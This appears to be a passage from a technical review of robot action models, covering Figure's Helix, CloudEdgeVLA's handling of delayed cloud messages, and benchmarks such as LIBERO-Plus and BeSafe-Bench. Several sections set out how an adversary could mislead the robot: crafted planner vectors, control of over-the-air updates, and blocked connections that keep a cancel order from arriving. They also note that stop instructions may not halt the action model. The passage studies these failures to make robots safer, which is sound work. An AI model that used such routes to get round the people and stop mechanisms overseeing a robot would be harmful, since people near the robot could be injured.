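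Figure trained this network entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 parallel environments. The network learned to reproduce over 1,000 hours of human movement, which Figure had converted to fit the robot's joints. The simulator varied its physical conditions widely so that the network would also work on a real robot. System 0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++ code.

Figure writes that System 0 ensures the robot moves "smoothly, safely, and stably", but "safely" appears to mean without falling over, and a balanced robot can still swing an arm into someone. Figure describes no maximum force, speed limit, forbidden area or certified stop. System 0 learned to follow targets from the layer above it, and it has no camera input, so it can detect a person only through contact.

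Learning from human movement may make some violent or contorted motions harder to produce, but Figure reports no test of this, and human movement includes striking and shoving. An engineer could have read the old C++ code to find out whether it limited speed or force, but someone has to test System 0 to learn what it prevents.

Protection can also come from outside the robot. During a ten-month pilot in 2025, Figure 02 moved more than 90,000 metal parts at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. BMW says it added safety barriers and partitions there, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. A barrier protects the people behind it whatever the planner outputs, but a family can't put one around a household robot that makes beds.

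Figure's former head of product safety, Robert Gruendel, has sued the company. He alleges that it dismissed him after he warned that its robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull, and that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance and that his claims are false. If he is right about the robots' strength, limits enforced below the neural networks matter a great deal.

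### The dishwasher and the trials in homes

The main evidence for Helix 02 is Figure's own video of a robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher. The robot walks around a full-sized kitchen for four minutes and performs 61 actions in sequence. With both hands occupied, it pushes a drawer shut with its hip and raises the dishwasher door with its foot. Figure says nobody intervened or reset the scene.

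The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* points out that Figure did not disclose an error rate or how many attempts the footage took. The dishes were plastic, and it is unclear how the robot would do in a different kitchen. The number of attempts matters a lot for such a long task. If each action succeeded 95% of the time and the robot couldn't recover from a failure, it would complete all 61 actions only about 4% of the time, so a team would need around 23 attempts on average to film one success. At 99% per action, the robot would finish more than half its runs. Figure says the robot does recover from some errors, which would improve these odds by an unknown amount.

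Figure provided better numbers for Helix 2.5 in September 2026. It tested the robot in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes where it had collected no data. The robot had to tidy toys, fold towels or make a bed, with no credit for partial success. It completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to Леви's *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. A version without the earlier training on videos of human activity completed 8.3%. These are also company figures without independent peer review, as Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes.

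In these trials, Figure counted an attempt as a failure whenever a person stepped in for safety reasons, according to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026). This is sensible, but the article doesn't give the number of interventions among the 183 failures. If there were a hundred, rather than ten, the robot may have often come close to hurting someone or breaking something instead of just being clumsy.

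### What the fast policy does with a bad vector

The planner message in Helix is a vector, a list of numbers, so the set of possible messages, M, contains every vector of the right length unless some check excludes some of them. Figure publishes neither the vector's length nor any such check. How much the fast policy limits the planner therefore depends on how it responds to vectors, and a vector can be bad in two ways.

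If the planner mistakes bleach for milk, it still outputs a normal vector. The fast policy was trained on many similar vectors and should carry out the wrong task competently. The labelling model wrote each instruction to fit a movement an operator had already made, so every example pairs a request with a robot carrying it out. The training data, as Figure describes them, include no case where the vector conflicts with the scene and the robot should stay still, so the policy would not have learned to do that.

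A memory fault or an intruder could produce a vector unlike any the planner would write. The fast policy learned only from vectors its planner produced, so its response could range from a harmless twitch to a fast swing. Figure has published no test of altered vectors.

*OpenHelix* reports that RoboFlamingo, an earlier action model, completed a simulated task in every trial when the objects stayed still and in none when they moved. The team attributes the failures to unfamiliar vectors, since RoboFlamingo's vectors stayed nearly constant during training and began to vary when objects moved. But a robot can fail by simply missing the object, so the experiment doesn't show whether unfamiliar vectors cause dangerous movements.

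Figure would need only one run for each vector and scene to test this, because a policy trained by ordinary regression normally gives the same output for the same input. NVIDIA would need several runs to test GR00T, which starts from random noise.

### Checking a message that nobody can read

During a task, the shared memory holds only numbers. No single number stands for "bleach" or "child", so an engineer can't write a rule that blocks any vector related to a child. After an accident, a log of the vectors would be less useful than a log of sentences, because investigators would have to run the fast policy again to work out what behavior each vector encoded.

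Engineers could build partial substitutes. The robot could stop when a vector falls far outside the planner's normal range, which might catch a memory fault but not the bleach case, where the vector is normal. A second network could learn to translate vectors into words, but its translations would be least reliable for vectors unlike its training data, and an adversary might use such vectors.

Another approach is to tie the vector to language during training. *OpenHelix* describes an earlier dual system, LCB, whose designers trained the planner to keep its vector close to a standard numerical representation of the instruction's text. A checker could then look up the known instruction nearest to a given vector. *OpenHelix* objects that this restricts the robot to the kinds of instruction the fast policy has already learned, which removes much of the benefit of using a large planner. Figure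 describes no such constraint for Helix.

The planner could also send an explicit refusal. In *RationalVLA* (2025), the planner produces one marker when the fast policy should act and another when the instruction makes no sense in the current scene. Figure's description of Helix includes no such refusal marker. The marker would not protect against a compromised planner, which would never send it.

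### What the policy's own cameras can correct

Fresh images let the fast policy correct many position errors. Figure's *Scaling Helix*, which covers package sorting, describes a robot that adjusts mid-movement when a package shifts or a grasp misses. Helix 02 can also use its palm cameras when a hand blocks the head camera's view, and its fingertips detect forces as small as three grams.

Errors about the goal are much harder for the fast policy to correct. When Figure asked a robot for "the desert item", it picked up a toy cactus. The link between deserts and cacti most likely came from the planner, which learned from internet text and images. The fast policy's vision network learned first in simulation, and the policy receives no text, so even with the ketchup bottle in view, it can't check the vector against the request. It may also share some of the planner's mistakes, since both models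 in the first Helix used the same cameras, and a smear on the lens would mislead both.

In November 2026 Brett Adcock, Figure's chief executive, posted a 41-second video in reply to Elon Musk, who had said that a robot told to fetch an apple would fail if someone moved the table. In the video, the robot picks up an apple when asked and puts it back, the person moves the table, and the robot finds the apple again. According to Playtech's *Un robot umanoid de la Figure AI răspunde provocării lui Elon Musk*, the person asked for the apple again after moving the table. This gave the planner time to produce a new vector for the new scene. Moving the table while the hand was reaching would have been a better test of the fast policy.

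### What running onboard removes and leaves

Because Helix runs both models on the robot, it can continue its task if the building's internet fails. An attacker on the network can't alter the planner's messages, because the vector never leaves the robot, and a fault in a cloud service can't interrupt many robots at once mid-task. Designs with a remote planner are exposed to all three problems.

Running the planner on the robot doesn't make it more accurate. A 7-billion-parameter planner that has to fit on an embedded chip may misjudge dangers more often than a larger cloud model, if the benchmark results for small models also apply to robots.

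Spoken commands still reach the planner directly. Figure's *Project Go-Big* gives "Go water the plants" as an example of a command the robot follows. Figure's announcements do not explain how a robot decides whose commands to follow, and a child or a visitor could ask for something dangerous. The first Helix controlled only the upper body, but Helix 02 also controls the legs, so a bad request can now also send the robot into another room.

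Software updates are the most important remaining route into the robot from outside. Sacra's *Figure's Helix Threatens Model Layer*, a piece of investor research, says that Figure updates its deployed robots over the air, and the Figure 03 robot can also send its data wirelessly. An update can replace the planner, the fast policy and System 0 together. Someone who controlled the updates would not need to search for a harmful vector, because they could change the policy that reads it. Koetsier's *Figure CEO Brett Adcock* (2026) reports that Figure had built its 1,000th Figure 03 by November 2026, so a single bad update could reach a large fleet. But Figure could try each update on a few robots first, whereas a cloud planner that goes wrong immediately affects every robot using it.

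The planner can also stop working even when no network is involved. The fast policy uses the most recent vector in memory, and Figure describes no limit on that vector's age. If the planner crashed while the robot was carrying a pan across the kitchen, the last vector would presumably stay in place. In two seconds the policy would take 400 more control steps towards the old goal. It could still steer around a chair that it saw in time, but an instruction to stop would not reach it.

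## CloudEdgeVLA: what the robot does when the cloud's message is late

Helix's planner runs on the robot, so its messages are normally fresh. When the planner runs in the cloud, its last message can be seconds old, and the delay varies. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, August 2026) introduced CloudEdgeVLA, a controller for handling these delays. The part near the robot combines the last message with a fresh camera image, so the robot keeps moving without ever waiting for the cloud.

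### The cloud model and the local head

The cloud half is a version of OpenVLA, the action model that DP-VLA also used. The local half consists of a small vision network and an "action head", a small network that outputs movements. They work together as follows:

1. The robot sends its camera image to the cloud and carries on without waiting.
2. The cloud model processes the image together with the instruction and returns 56 latent vectors, one for each of the seven numbers in each of the next eight movements.
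3. When the vectors arrive, the robot stores them in place of the previous set.
4. At every step, the local vision network processes the current image, and the action head combines the result with the stored vectors to produce an action chunk.

The action head receives no text, so the vectors are its only source for the instruction.

### Training on pairs of images

For each training example, the team takes one moment in a recorded demonstration and picks two images, the current one and one from between 1 and 20 steps earlier. The cloud model processes both with the same instruction, which gives a fresh set of vectors and a stale set. The action head combines each set with the current image and predicts a movement from each. Training then reduces the loss

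L = (1 − λ)|â_fresh − a| + λ|â_stale − a|,

where a is the movement the human operator made at the current moment, â_fresh and â_stale are the two predictions, and λ sets how much the stale one counts. The team starts λ at zero and raises it gradually, so that the cloud model learns the task before it has to cope with delay.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and the operator moved the gripper 2 cm. If the head predicts 2.2 cm from the fresh vectors and 3 cm from the stale ones, the loss is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6, mostly from the stale prediction. The stale vectors come from an older image, which may show the gripper high above the table when it has already reached the mug. If the vectors encode the gripper's position, they cause a different error in the head's prediction each time. Vectors that encode "put the mug in the box" are useful at any age. Training therefore pushes the cloud model towards sending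 the task and the head towards taking positions from its own camera. Peng, Ma and colleagues note that the loss encourages this division but doesn't guarantee it.

CloudEdgeVLA is trained with many time offsets, whereas Figure trained Helix with only one. Its head does not receive the age of the cloud's message as an input. *Asynchronous Robot Policies* (Dey, Van Gool and Paudel, 2026) adds that input to the fast network. In that paper's tests, the slow model could run at a tenth of its usual rate with no significant loss of performance.

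### Success with delays of up to 40 steps

The team tested CloudEdgeVLA on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks for a robot arm, and made 50 attempts per task. The cloud model received images of random age up to a set maximum, so the delay in a "40-step" test averages about 20 steps. If the arm takes 20 steps a second, the 40-step maximum is two seconds.

The main competitor was *VLASH* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which handles delay by predicting where the robot itself will be. The arm keeps carrying out movements it already has while the model computes, so software can add those movements to the arm's current position. If the gripper is at 10 cm and has two movements of 1 cm left, the model plans from 12 cm. But the image is still old, so this can't correct for an object that someone has moved.

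The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across the four suites.

| Method | No delay | Up to 10 steps | Up to 20 steps | Up to 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudEdgeVLA | 91.7–97.9% | 83.2–94.4% | 78.1–92.1% | 63.8–78.0% |
| VLASH | 93.5–99.6% | 45.6–62.8% | 5.0–28.2% | 0–6.4% |
| UniVLA, a single-path model | 93.2–96.6% | 27.4–48.2% | 0.4–21.8% | 0–3.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, a single-path model | 93.4–98.6% | 3.6–26.2% | 0–4.0% | 0% |

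A single-path model turns each image into movements through one network, with no separate local view. The team fed these models old images without retraining them, so their collapse is unsurprising. The delays were also far outside VLASH's intended range. Tang and colleagues tested it on LIBERO with delays of 0 to 3 steps, and *FlashVLA* (2026) separately measured its success at 93.1% with a delay of four. CloudEdgeVLA had trained on delays of up to 20 steps and still averaged 73.5% at 40, which is impressive, but a fairer comparison would also retrain VLASH for long delays.

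### What the cloud and the local part each contribute

The team trained several versions of the design to find out which parts matter, and tested them on LIBERO's Object suite with delays of up to 10 steps.

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Full system | 94.2% |
| No local vision | 80.6% |
| Larger local vision network | 94.8% |
| Trained only on fresh vectors | 84.6% |
| Trained only on stale vectors | 92.4% |

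The local camera view adds 13.6 percentage points. Even without it, the system did far better than OpenVLA-OFT, the model it builds on, which scored 3.6% on the same suite with the same delay. Much of the improvement over OpenVLA-OFT therefore seems to come from training on old images. Objects in LIBERO mostly stay still until the arm touches them, so an image that is 10 steps old is still a good guide to where they are. Local vision should matter more with longer delays or moving objects, but CloudEdgeVLA doesn't report this comparison for either.

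A second test measures how a change in the message affects the movement. The team gave the cloud model older and older images from recorded demonstrations and measured how much its vectors drifted (D_h) and how much the predicted movements drifted (D_a). The ratio κ = D_a / D_h is roughly the share of a change in the message that the head passes on to the arm. The results for images 20 steps old are:

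| | OpenVLA-OFT | CloudEdgeVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Drift in the cloud's vectors, D_h | 0.391 | 0.160 |
| Share passed on, κ | 1.082 | 0.295 |
| Drift in the movements, D_a | 0.423 | 0.047 |

The cloud vectors drifted 2.4 times less, and the head passed on 3.7 times less of the drift, so the movements drifted 9 times less. A head that always produced the same movement would also score well on this measure, but the team ruled that out by checking that CloudEdgeVLA's movements stayed close to the operator's. The training left CloudEdgeVLA slightly less accurate than OpenVLA-OFT when the images were fresh.

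### The test on a real arm

The team also had a Franka arm put a toy bear in a box. The local part ran on a workstation and the cloud model on a second graphics card, and the team added an artificial delay between them. In half of the trials, someone moved the target by up to 10 cm while the arm was reaching. Each result below comes from ten trials.

| Added delay | VLASH, target still / moved | CloudEdgeVLA, target still / moved |
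|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 100% / 90% | 100% / 90% |
| 400 ms | 60% / 30% | 90% / 90% |
| 1,000 ms | 0% / 0% | 80% / 70% |

The added delay comes on top of the system's normal delay, which CloudEdgeVLA doesn't report. With ten trials, an 80% success rate is compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 97%, so the test can't show how fast CloudEdgeVLA's performance degrades as the delay grows. The gap between the two methods at 1,000 ms is too large to be chance. The trials with a moved target are the most informative, because the vectors described the target's old position and the head could correct it from its own camera.

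### How long a cloud model takes to answer

One second is a short delay for a large cloud model. *LocalNav* (Baumann, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) timed 475 queries from a navigation system to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The mean round trip was 10.86 seconds, with a median of 9.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 5.74 seconds. At 20 steps a second, the mean is 217 steps, more than five times the longest delay in the CloudEdgeVLA tests.

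Most of that time is probably the model's computation, since even the slowest connection Jiang and colleagues modelled added far less than a second. A cloud model that sends vectors without first writing out its reasoning should respond much faster than Gemini did here.

LocalNav can tolerate such delays because its planner makes only a few decisions per search. The planner sends a call such as `navigate(object_id)`, and a policy on the robot drives to the object and avoids obstacles. Baumann and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to run on the robot's own computer in place of Gemini. After they shortened its answers and compressed the model, it took about 7 seconds per query, faster than the cloud but still slow. It found the target in 34.5% of simulated searches, compared with 41.6% for Gemini.

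### Letting old advice fade

In June 2026 another team, Peng, He and colleagues, published *Slow Brain, Fast Planner*, a method for a delivery robot on pavements that gives a message less weight as it ages. The "planner" in the title is the onboard policy, and the "slow brain" is a VLM in the cloud. Five times a second, the onboard policy proposes and scores 64 paths for the next four seconds. Software draws the 18 best on the camera image with a number beside each, and the VLM replies with one number or "stop".

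When the reply arrives, the robot has moved and has a new set of paths. The software therefore gives a bonus to new paths that resemble the rest of the chosen one, and multiplies the bonus by

w = exp(−age / τ),

where τ is 5 seconds on the real robot. A reply that is 2.7 seconds old, the median in one run over a 4G connection, keeps 58% of its weight. One as old as LocalNav's average would keep 11%. A variant called Probability Fusion also caps the VLM's share of the decision, at 75% for a brand-new reply.

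In simulation, the method that adds the bonus directly to the scores succeeded in more than 80% of runs with delays of up to 5 seconds. A robot that only followed the VLM's last chosen path almost never succeeded once the delay reached 4 seconds. On five real routes, a person supervised the robot and took over whenever it was about to leave the pavement or hit something.

| How the robot used the VLM | Takeovers per 100 m |
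|---|---|
| Not at all | 3.49 |
| Followed the last chosen path until the next reply | 8.15 |
| Added a fading bonus | 1.31 |
| Probability Fusion | 0.87 |

A robot that followed old advice exactly needed more rescuing than one with no advice. CloudEdgeVLA doesn't report the number of runs, so the difference between the two fading methods may not be meaningful.

This is also the narrowest planner message in any of these designs, since the VLM can only choose a number or stop. A wrong number could still send the robot towards someone, though at no more than 0.5 m/s. In one example from Peng, He and colleagues, several of the numbered paths lead towards a pedestrian, according to the VLM's explanation. Their claim that any choice is "safe by construction" because the onboard policy has already checked the paths is therefore too strong.

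### Sending the answer before it is finished

Another way to reduce delay is to send guidance before the slow model has finished its answer. *Token-Wise Latent Streaming from Slow Reasoners to Fast Planners* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, July 2026) does this for robots that follow spoken-style directions through buildings with people in them. The VLM writes answers such as "move forward 75 cm" one piece at a time. As it writes, a small network compresses the VLM's internal numbers into eight latent vectors and passes them to the fast policy, which updates its path each time it receives them.

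The team tested this in a simulator where pedestrians keep walking while the model computes. Compared with waiting for the full answer, streaming had these effects:

| | Wait for the answer | Stream |
|---|---|---|
| Time per update | 0.788 s | 0.185 s |
| Average pedestrian movement per update | 21 cm | 5 cm |
| Reached the goal | 24.8% | 34.8% |
| Human collision rate | 29.7% | 29.3% |

Fresher guidance got the robot to its goal more often but hardly changed how often it hit people. The collision rate was still 24.8% when the simulator paused during each computation, so delay isn't the main cause of those collisions.

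The fast policy proposes several paths, and a separate network, the safety critic, chooses one based only on collision risk and smoothness. The critic never receives the goal, so a bad message can't directly change how it evaluates the paths. But the message does affect which paths the fast policy proposes, and Hu and colleagues describe no option to reject them all. Streaming also makes the planner harder to check, because the robot starts acting on the vectors before a program could read the finished sentence.

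### Late messages and false messages

All of these experiments study late messages, which were right when the planner sent them but arrived after the world had changed. None deliberately sends a false message, one that was wrong from the start because the planner was faulty or compromised. The VLMs in the navigation tests no doubt made some mistakes, but the teams don't separate the effects of those mistakes from the effects of delay.

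In a simulation in *Slow Brain, Fast Planner*, the adviser always picks the best path but reports it late. In one comparison at a 2-second delay, switching off the fading, which discounts older messages, reduced the robot's average error slightly, from 3.485 m to 3.456 m. There is little reason to discount advice that is never wrong. The team kept the fading because on a real street an old answer can become wrong. Tuning a robot only on tests of this kind would make it rely too much on messages.

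CloudEdgeVLA's training has the same bias. The two images in each pair come from the same demonstration and share one instruction, so the goal in the old message is always still correct. Suppose a user asks the robot to put a mug in the dishwasher, then says she hasn't finished her coffee. Until a new message arrives, the head has the old vectors and a clear view of the mug, so the robot will probably pick the mug up without difficulty. A policy that coped badly with delay might well have missed, so robustness to delay makes the robot better at carrying out a goal that no longer applies.

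Giving the fast network the age of each message, as Dey and colleagues do, isn't enough by itself to make it slow down or stop when a message is old. Their training examples are also demonstrations of a robot doing its task, so the network learns to work well with an old message.

CloudEdgeVLA's head would most likely follow a false message, despite the low value of κ. The vectors in that test differed only in age, within a single task. In LIBERO's Goal suite, the tasks share the same objects and layout and differ in what the robot has to do, so the head can only tell them apart through the vectors. Since CloudEdgeVLA succeeds in 96.5% of these tasks without delay, its head must follow the goal it receives. Giving the head vectors computed for a different instruction and recording what the arm does would be an easy way to test whether it also follows a false goal, but CloudEdgeVLA reports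 no such test.

### When messages stop coming

CloudEdgeVLA has no limit on how old its stored vectors can get, so by design it would keep using the last set after losing its connection. The team acknowledges that a long disconnection can make even the task out of date, and says that real robots still need timestamps and a local fallback. Timestamps would also fix the smaller problem that CloudEdgeVLA keeps whichever reply arrived last, even if an earlier arrival was based on a newer image. Peng, He and colleagues found that replies over a mobile network often arrive out of order.

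If the delivery robot's newest valid reply is more than 5 seconds old, the robot either stops or continues on the onboard policy alone, with cautious stopping switched on. In the run for which the team plotted delays, the slowest reply took 4.5 seconds, so the 5-second limit fits that VLM. With LocalNav's median reply time of 9.5 seconds, more than half of the replies would be too old on arrival.

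A robot that loses its planner has three basic options:

| Response | Suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A wheeled robot on a pavement, or an arm with an empty gripper | Stopping can itself be dangerous |
| Finish the current step, then stop | Short steps whose end the robot can detect, such as reaching a marked place | The user may have cancelled the step |
| Continue | An onboard policy that can choose safe actions without the planner | The robot may pursue an outdated goal indefinitely |

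Stopping can be unsafe, because an arm that freezes while pouring from a kettle keeps pouring, and a delivery robot that freezes on a crossing blocks traffic. The robot needs a short onboard routine that ends in a safe state, such as setting the kettle upright or rolling to the kerb. Finishing the current step works well for LocalNav, whose onboard policy can tell when it has reached a location. It works less well for "pack the rain jacket into the luggage" if only the cloud planner can judge whether the jacket is in. Continuing makes most sense for the delivery robot, because its onboard policy can already drive without the VLM, though it needed four times as many takeovers that way as with Probability Fusion. CloudEdgeVLA's head can't continue on its own because it has no task information without the vectors.

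The choice also affects what someone who can only block the connection could do. They could halt a robot that stops when messages cease, or keep a cancellation from reaching one that continues. The second is worse if the robot is doing something dangerous, though a stop button that works without the cloud would help.

For most household tasks, a reasonable rule would be for the robot to finish the current step within a fixed time and then move to a safe resting position. The limit should depend on the step, perhaps a second for pouring and a minute for crossing a room. But it detects only missing messages, because a false message also restarts the clock.

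## Tests of action models given wrong or hazardous instructions

An action model that receives a wrong instruction can follow it, ignore it or refuse it. The instruction may be wrong because the planner mistook bleach for milk, or because an adversary controls the planner. Most tests can't distinguish these three responses, because researchers give the model correct instructions and count how often it succeeds. Two simulated benchmarks, LIBERO-Plus and BeSafe-Bench, come closer to distinguishing them.

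### Changing the scene and the words

Peng, Ma and colleagues tested CloudEdgeVLA on 40 simulated tasks from LIBERO. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed one thing at a time in these tasks: the camera position, the arm's starting pose, the lighting, the background, the layout of objects, the image quality or the wording of the instruction. They generated 14,000 variants, discarded those that all or most of their models solved, and kept 10,030. They tested ten open action models, including OpenVLA, several versions of OpenVLA-OFT, and π0.

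A language model reworded the instructions by adding irrelevant context, requiring the robot to infer more, or describing objects indirectly, so that a plate became "the flat surface used for holding food". Rewording lowered success by 25 percentage points on average, compared with 62 for moving the camera and 60 for changing the arm's starting pose. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell only from 97.1% to 81.5% with the reworded instructions.

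The drop could be this small because the models understand language well. They could also be picking out keywords, but Fei and colleagues think this unlikely because OpenVLA-OFT still did well on the indirect descriptions, which remove the keywords. A third possibility, which two further tests support, is that the models rely mostly on the scene and make little use of the words.

### Removing the instruction and replacing the goal

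Fei and colleagues gave the models an empty instruction. On LIBERO's Object suite, where the arm puts a named grocery item in a basket, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded about as often as with the normal instruction. When they blacked out all the camera images instead, success fell to nearly zero across the models they tested.

They then kept the scene but changed the instruction to name a different object in it, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, and changed the success condition to match. Success fell nearly to zero, and in almost all the recorded runs the arm carried out the original task. When told to pick up the butter, it put the alphabet soup in the basket. The models could probably pick up butter, since another task in the suite requires it. They had apparently learned to choose the object based on how the groceries were arranged.

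Fei and colleagues' claim that models tend to ignore instructions completely is too strong. All ten tasks in the Goal suite share one scene, so a model that ignored its instructions would succeed about one time in ten. The table compares success with reworded instructions on the two suites.

| Model | Ordinary LIBERO, four suites | Reworded, Object suite | Reworded, Goal suite |
|---|---|---|---|
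| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 99.0% | 53.2% |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5% | 80.8% | 45.4% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 86.9% | 45.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 70.0% | 39.3% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 71.5% | 47.3% |

Rewording the instructions hurt performance much more on the Goal suite, so the models do use the words when the scene alone doesn't determine the task. CloudEdgeVLA's high success on the same suite also suggests this.

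One result is hard to reconcile with this. Fei and colleagues report that the empty instruction caused a significant drop only on the Long suite, whose tasks have several steps, but it should have caused a large drop on the Goal suite too. Small differences in the starting positions may reveal the task in the Goal suite, or the paper's sentence may describe its chart loosely.

### Resisting a bad instruction by accident

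An action model that responds to the scene rather than the instruction may protect people from a faulty planner. If the planner asks for drain cleaner in a place where the robot has always fetched soup, the robot may fetch the soup. But the model does this without checking whether the request is safe, and it would fail to follow a sensible request in the same way.

Suppose a household robot receives 1,000 instructions, of which 2 are harmful mistakes and 20 are corrections such as "leave that cup, it's hot". If the action model ignores half of all instructions regardless of content, on average it avoids one harmful action and fails to follow ten corrections.

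An order to stop could fail in the same way. Fei and colleagues did not test one, but they did test an empty instruction, which is nearly equivalent, and OpenVLA-OFT still put the groceries in the basket. A planner can't halt such a robot by leaving the instruction blank. Telling it to stop may not work either, because demonstrations seldom show a robot abandoning a task on request. A dependable stop therefore has to bypass the action model.

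Reliance on the scene can also cause harm when the planner's instruction is correct. Success dropped sharply when the target objects were in new positions, and Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised locations. If someone leaves bleach where the milk usually stands, such a model might pick up the bleach when asked for milk.

The accidental protection is also unreliable against an adversary, who needs only one harmful instruction that the model follows. It disappears in scenes where several tasks are possible and the instruction determines which one the model attempts, as in the Goal suite and most kitchens.

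### Retests of newer models in 2026

Several 2026 papers report LIBERO-Plus scores for newer models, and the language scores have hardly changed. The best of the ten original models scored 81.0% on reworded instructions. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports 80.1% for a new method that represents movements relative to the scene. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a model called ABot-M0 completed 1,289 of 1,537 reworded tasks (83.9%), and the paper warns that this does not show that the model understands every variation in language.

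*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) describes a method that made a model much less sensitive to visual changes. The model's language score stayed low, partly because of poor language grounding (a weak link between words and the things they refer to), according to the paper.

More varied training data didn't solve the problem either. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 extra demonstrations, some with reworded instructions. Success rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 47.6% to 55.1% with reworded instructions on the Goal suite.

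*LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a separate benchmark, includes a version of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 trained for LIBERO. Its success rate stayed between 61% and 62% at all three levels of paraphrasing, and between 61.5% and 64.5% with distractor instructions. With typing errors, it fell from 61% at the mildest level to 42.5% at the most severe, so the text evidently affects the model's movements. The model might still carry out the usual task when the instruction names a different one.

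None of these papers appears to repeat the empty-instruction or replaced-goal test, the two most relevant to wrong instructions. The evidence that action models disregard their instructions therefore still comes mainly from 2024 and 2025 models.

### Scoring success and safety together

A planner can also send a reasonable instruction but overlook a hazard in the room. *BeSafe-Bench* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the action model avoids the hazard by itself. The benchmark has 1,312 tasks for four kinds of AI agent, and one part covers action models that control a simulated arm with movements such as picking up, stacking, opening and switching on.

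For this part, Li and colleagues had GPT-5 add physical risks to the scenes of existing LIBERO tasks. The user's request is still well meant, and the model receives only camera images and the instruction, with no list of dangers. Software checks whether the arm completed the task and whether it triggered the risk. An unsafe intention doesn't count if it has no effect on the scene.

The tests covered OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, a successor to π0. OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT had further training on LIBERO-90, a set of related tasks, but π0.5 did not. Each run had one of four outcomes.

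| Outcome | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the task safely | 30.0% | 35.2% | 13.9% |
| Completed the task unsafely | 19.8% | 21.7% | 10.0% |
| Failed safely | 28.5% | 17.8% | 38.3% |
| Failed unsafely | 21.7% | 25.4% | 37.8% |
| All unsafe runs | 41.5% | 47.0% | 47.8% |

*BeSafe-Bench* reports 51.67% for OpenVLA's unsafe failures, but that would make the four outcomes add up to 130%. The table uses 21.67%, which agrees with the other figures in the row.

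Li and colleagues do not state the number of runs for this part, but every percentage is consistent with 540 runs per model. With that many runs, the margin of error on each unsafe share would be about four percentage points, so the table gives little reason to rank the models by safety. All three models acted unsafely in over 40% of runs.

Of the runs in which the arm completed its task, 38% to 42% were unsafe, depending on the model. A test that measured only success would have counted these runs as good results. Adding the hazards generally lowered task completion less than it lowered safety, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the models often continue along learned paths without adapting to the danger. This is consistent with the replaced-goal test, in which the models kept doing the task they had learned.

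The benchmark has no separate category for refusals, so an arm that misses the cup and touches nothing else also counts as failing safely. The share of "failed safely" runs is highest for π0.5, probably because it had not trained on these tasks and could do fewer of them.

A planner above the action model might not catch these hazards. In another part of the benchmark, five vision-language models planned household tasks by choosing from a list of skills, and between 64% and 70% of their runs were unsafe. The tasks and simulator differ, so these figures don't show that planners are less safe than action models.

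### Training action models to respect safety limits

SafeVLA, a 2025 method, adds safety constraints when it trains an action model by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions and learns from a score. Methods of this kind typically solve a problem of the form

maximise J_task subject to J_cost ≤ d,

where J_task is the model's average score on the task, J_cost is the average safety cost it accumulates in a run, and d is the permitted cost. In practice, the training software often maximises J_task − μ(J_cost − d), and raises the penalty μ while the average cost is above d.

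The limit applies to an average, so if each collision counts as 1 and d is 0.1, a model that collides in one run out of ten satisfies it. *VLSA* (2025) argues that this kind of training therefore treats safety as a soft objective, and proposes a layer that enforces constraints while the robot runs, without retraining.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) addresses the problem during training with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory that identifies the states from which the robot can still avoid a violation. For example, a hand that moves towards a glass at 0.5 m/s and can decelerate at 2 m/s² needs 0.5² / (2 × 2) = 0.0625 m, or about 6 cm, to stop. If the glass is 5 cm away, the hand is already in an unsafe state, even though it hasn't touched anything.

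In ShieldVLA, a network learns to estimate the boundary of the safe region from camera images. Training improves task performance inside the region and teaches the robot to recover near the boundary. Labelling every moment of each run by hand would take too long, so a vision-language model scores the images for safety against written criteria. Across five navigation and manipulation benchmarks, *ShieldVLA* reports 57% lower accumulated safety cost on average and a success rate 13 percentage points higher than SafeVLA's.

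Learning by trial and error is also risky on a real robot. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) gives this risk and the expense of collecting physical trials as reasons why safety training is harder to apply to action models than to chatbots. *SafeDojo* (2026) avoids real collisions by training inside a video world model, a network that predicts what the cameras would show after each movement. It estimates collision risk from the network's internal representation of the predicted future.

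These methods could reduce the kind of failure Li and colleagues measured, where the instruction is harmless but the scene contains a hazard. They offer less protection when the instruction itself is wrong. Pouring bleach into a child's cup causes no collision, so a collision-based penalty would be zero and the model would get its full task score. ShieldVLA's written criteria could in principle cover such cases, but only if the designers included them and the scoring model recognised the bleach. *RationalVLA*'s refusals come from the planner, not from the part that moves the arm.

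### Wrong messages to the fast half

The central experiment for two-part models would be to give the fast half either a wrong subgoal (an instruction for one step of a task) or a vector computed for a different instruction, and record what the arm does. Nobody appears to have published this experiment. The closest published work uses old vectors and unhelpful subgoals.

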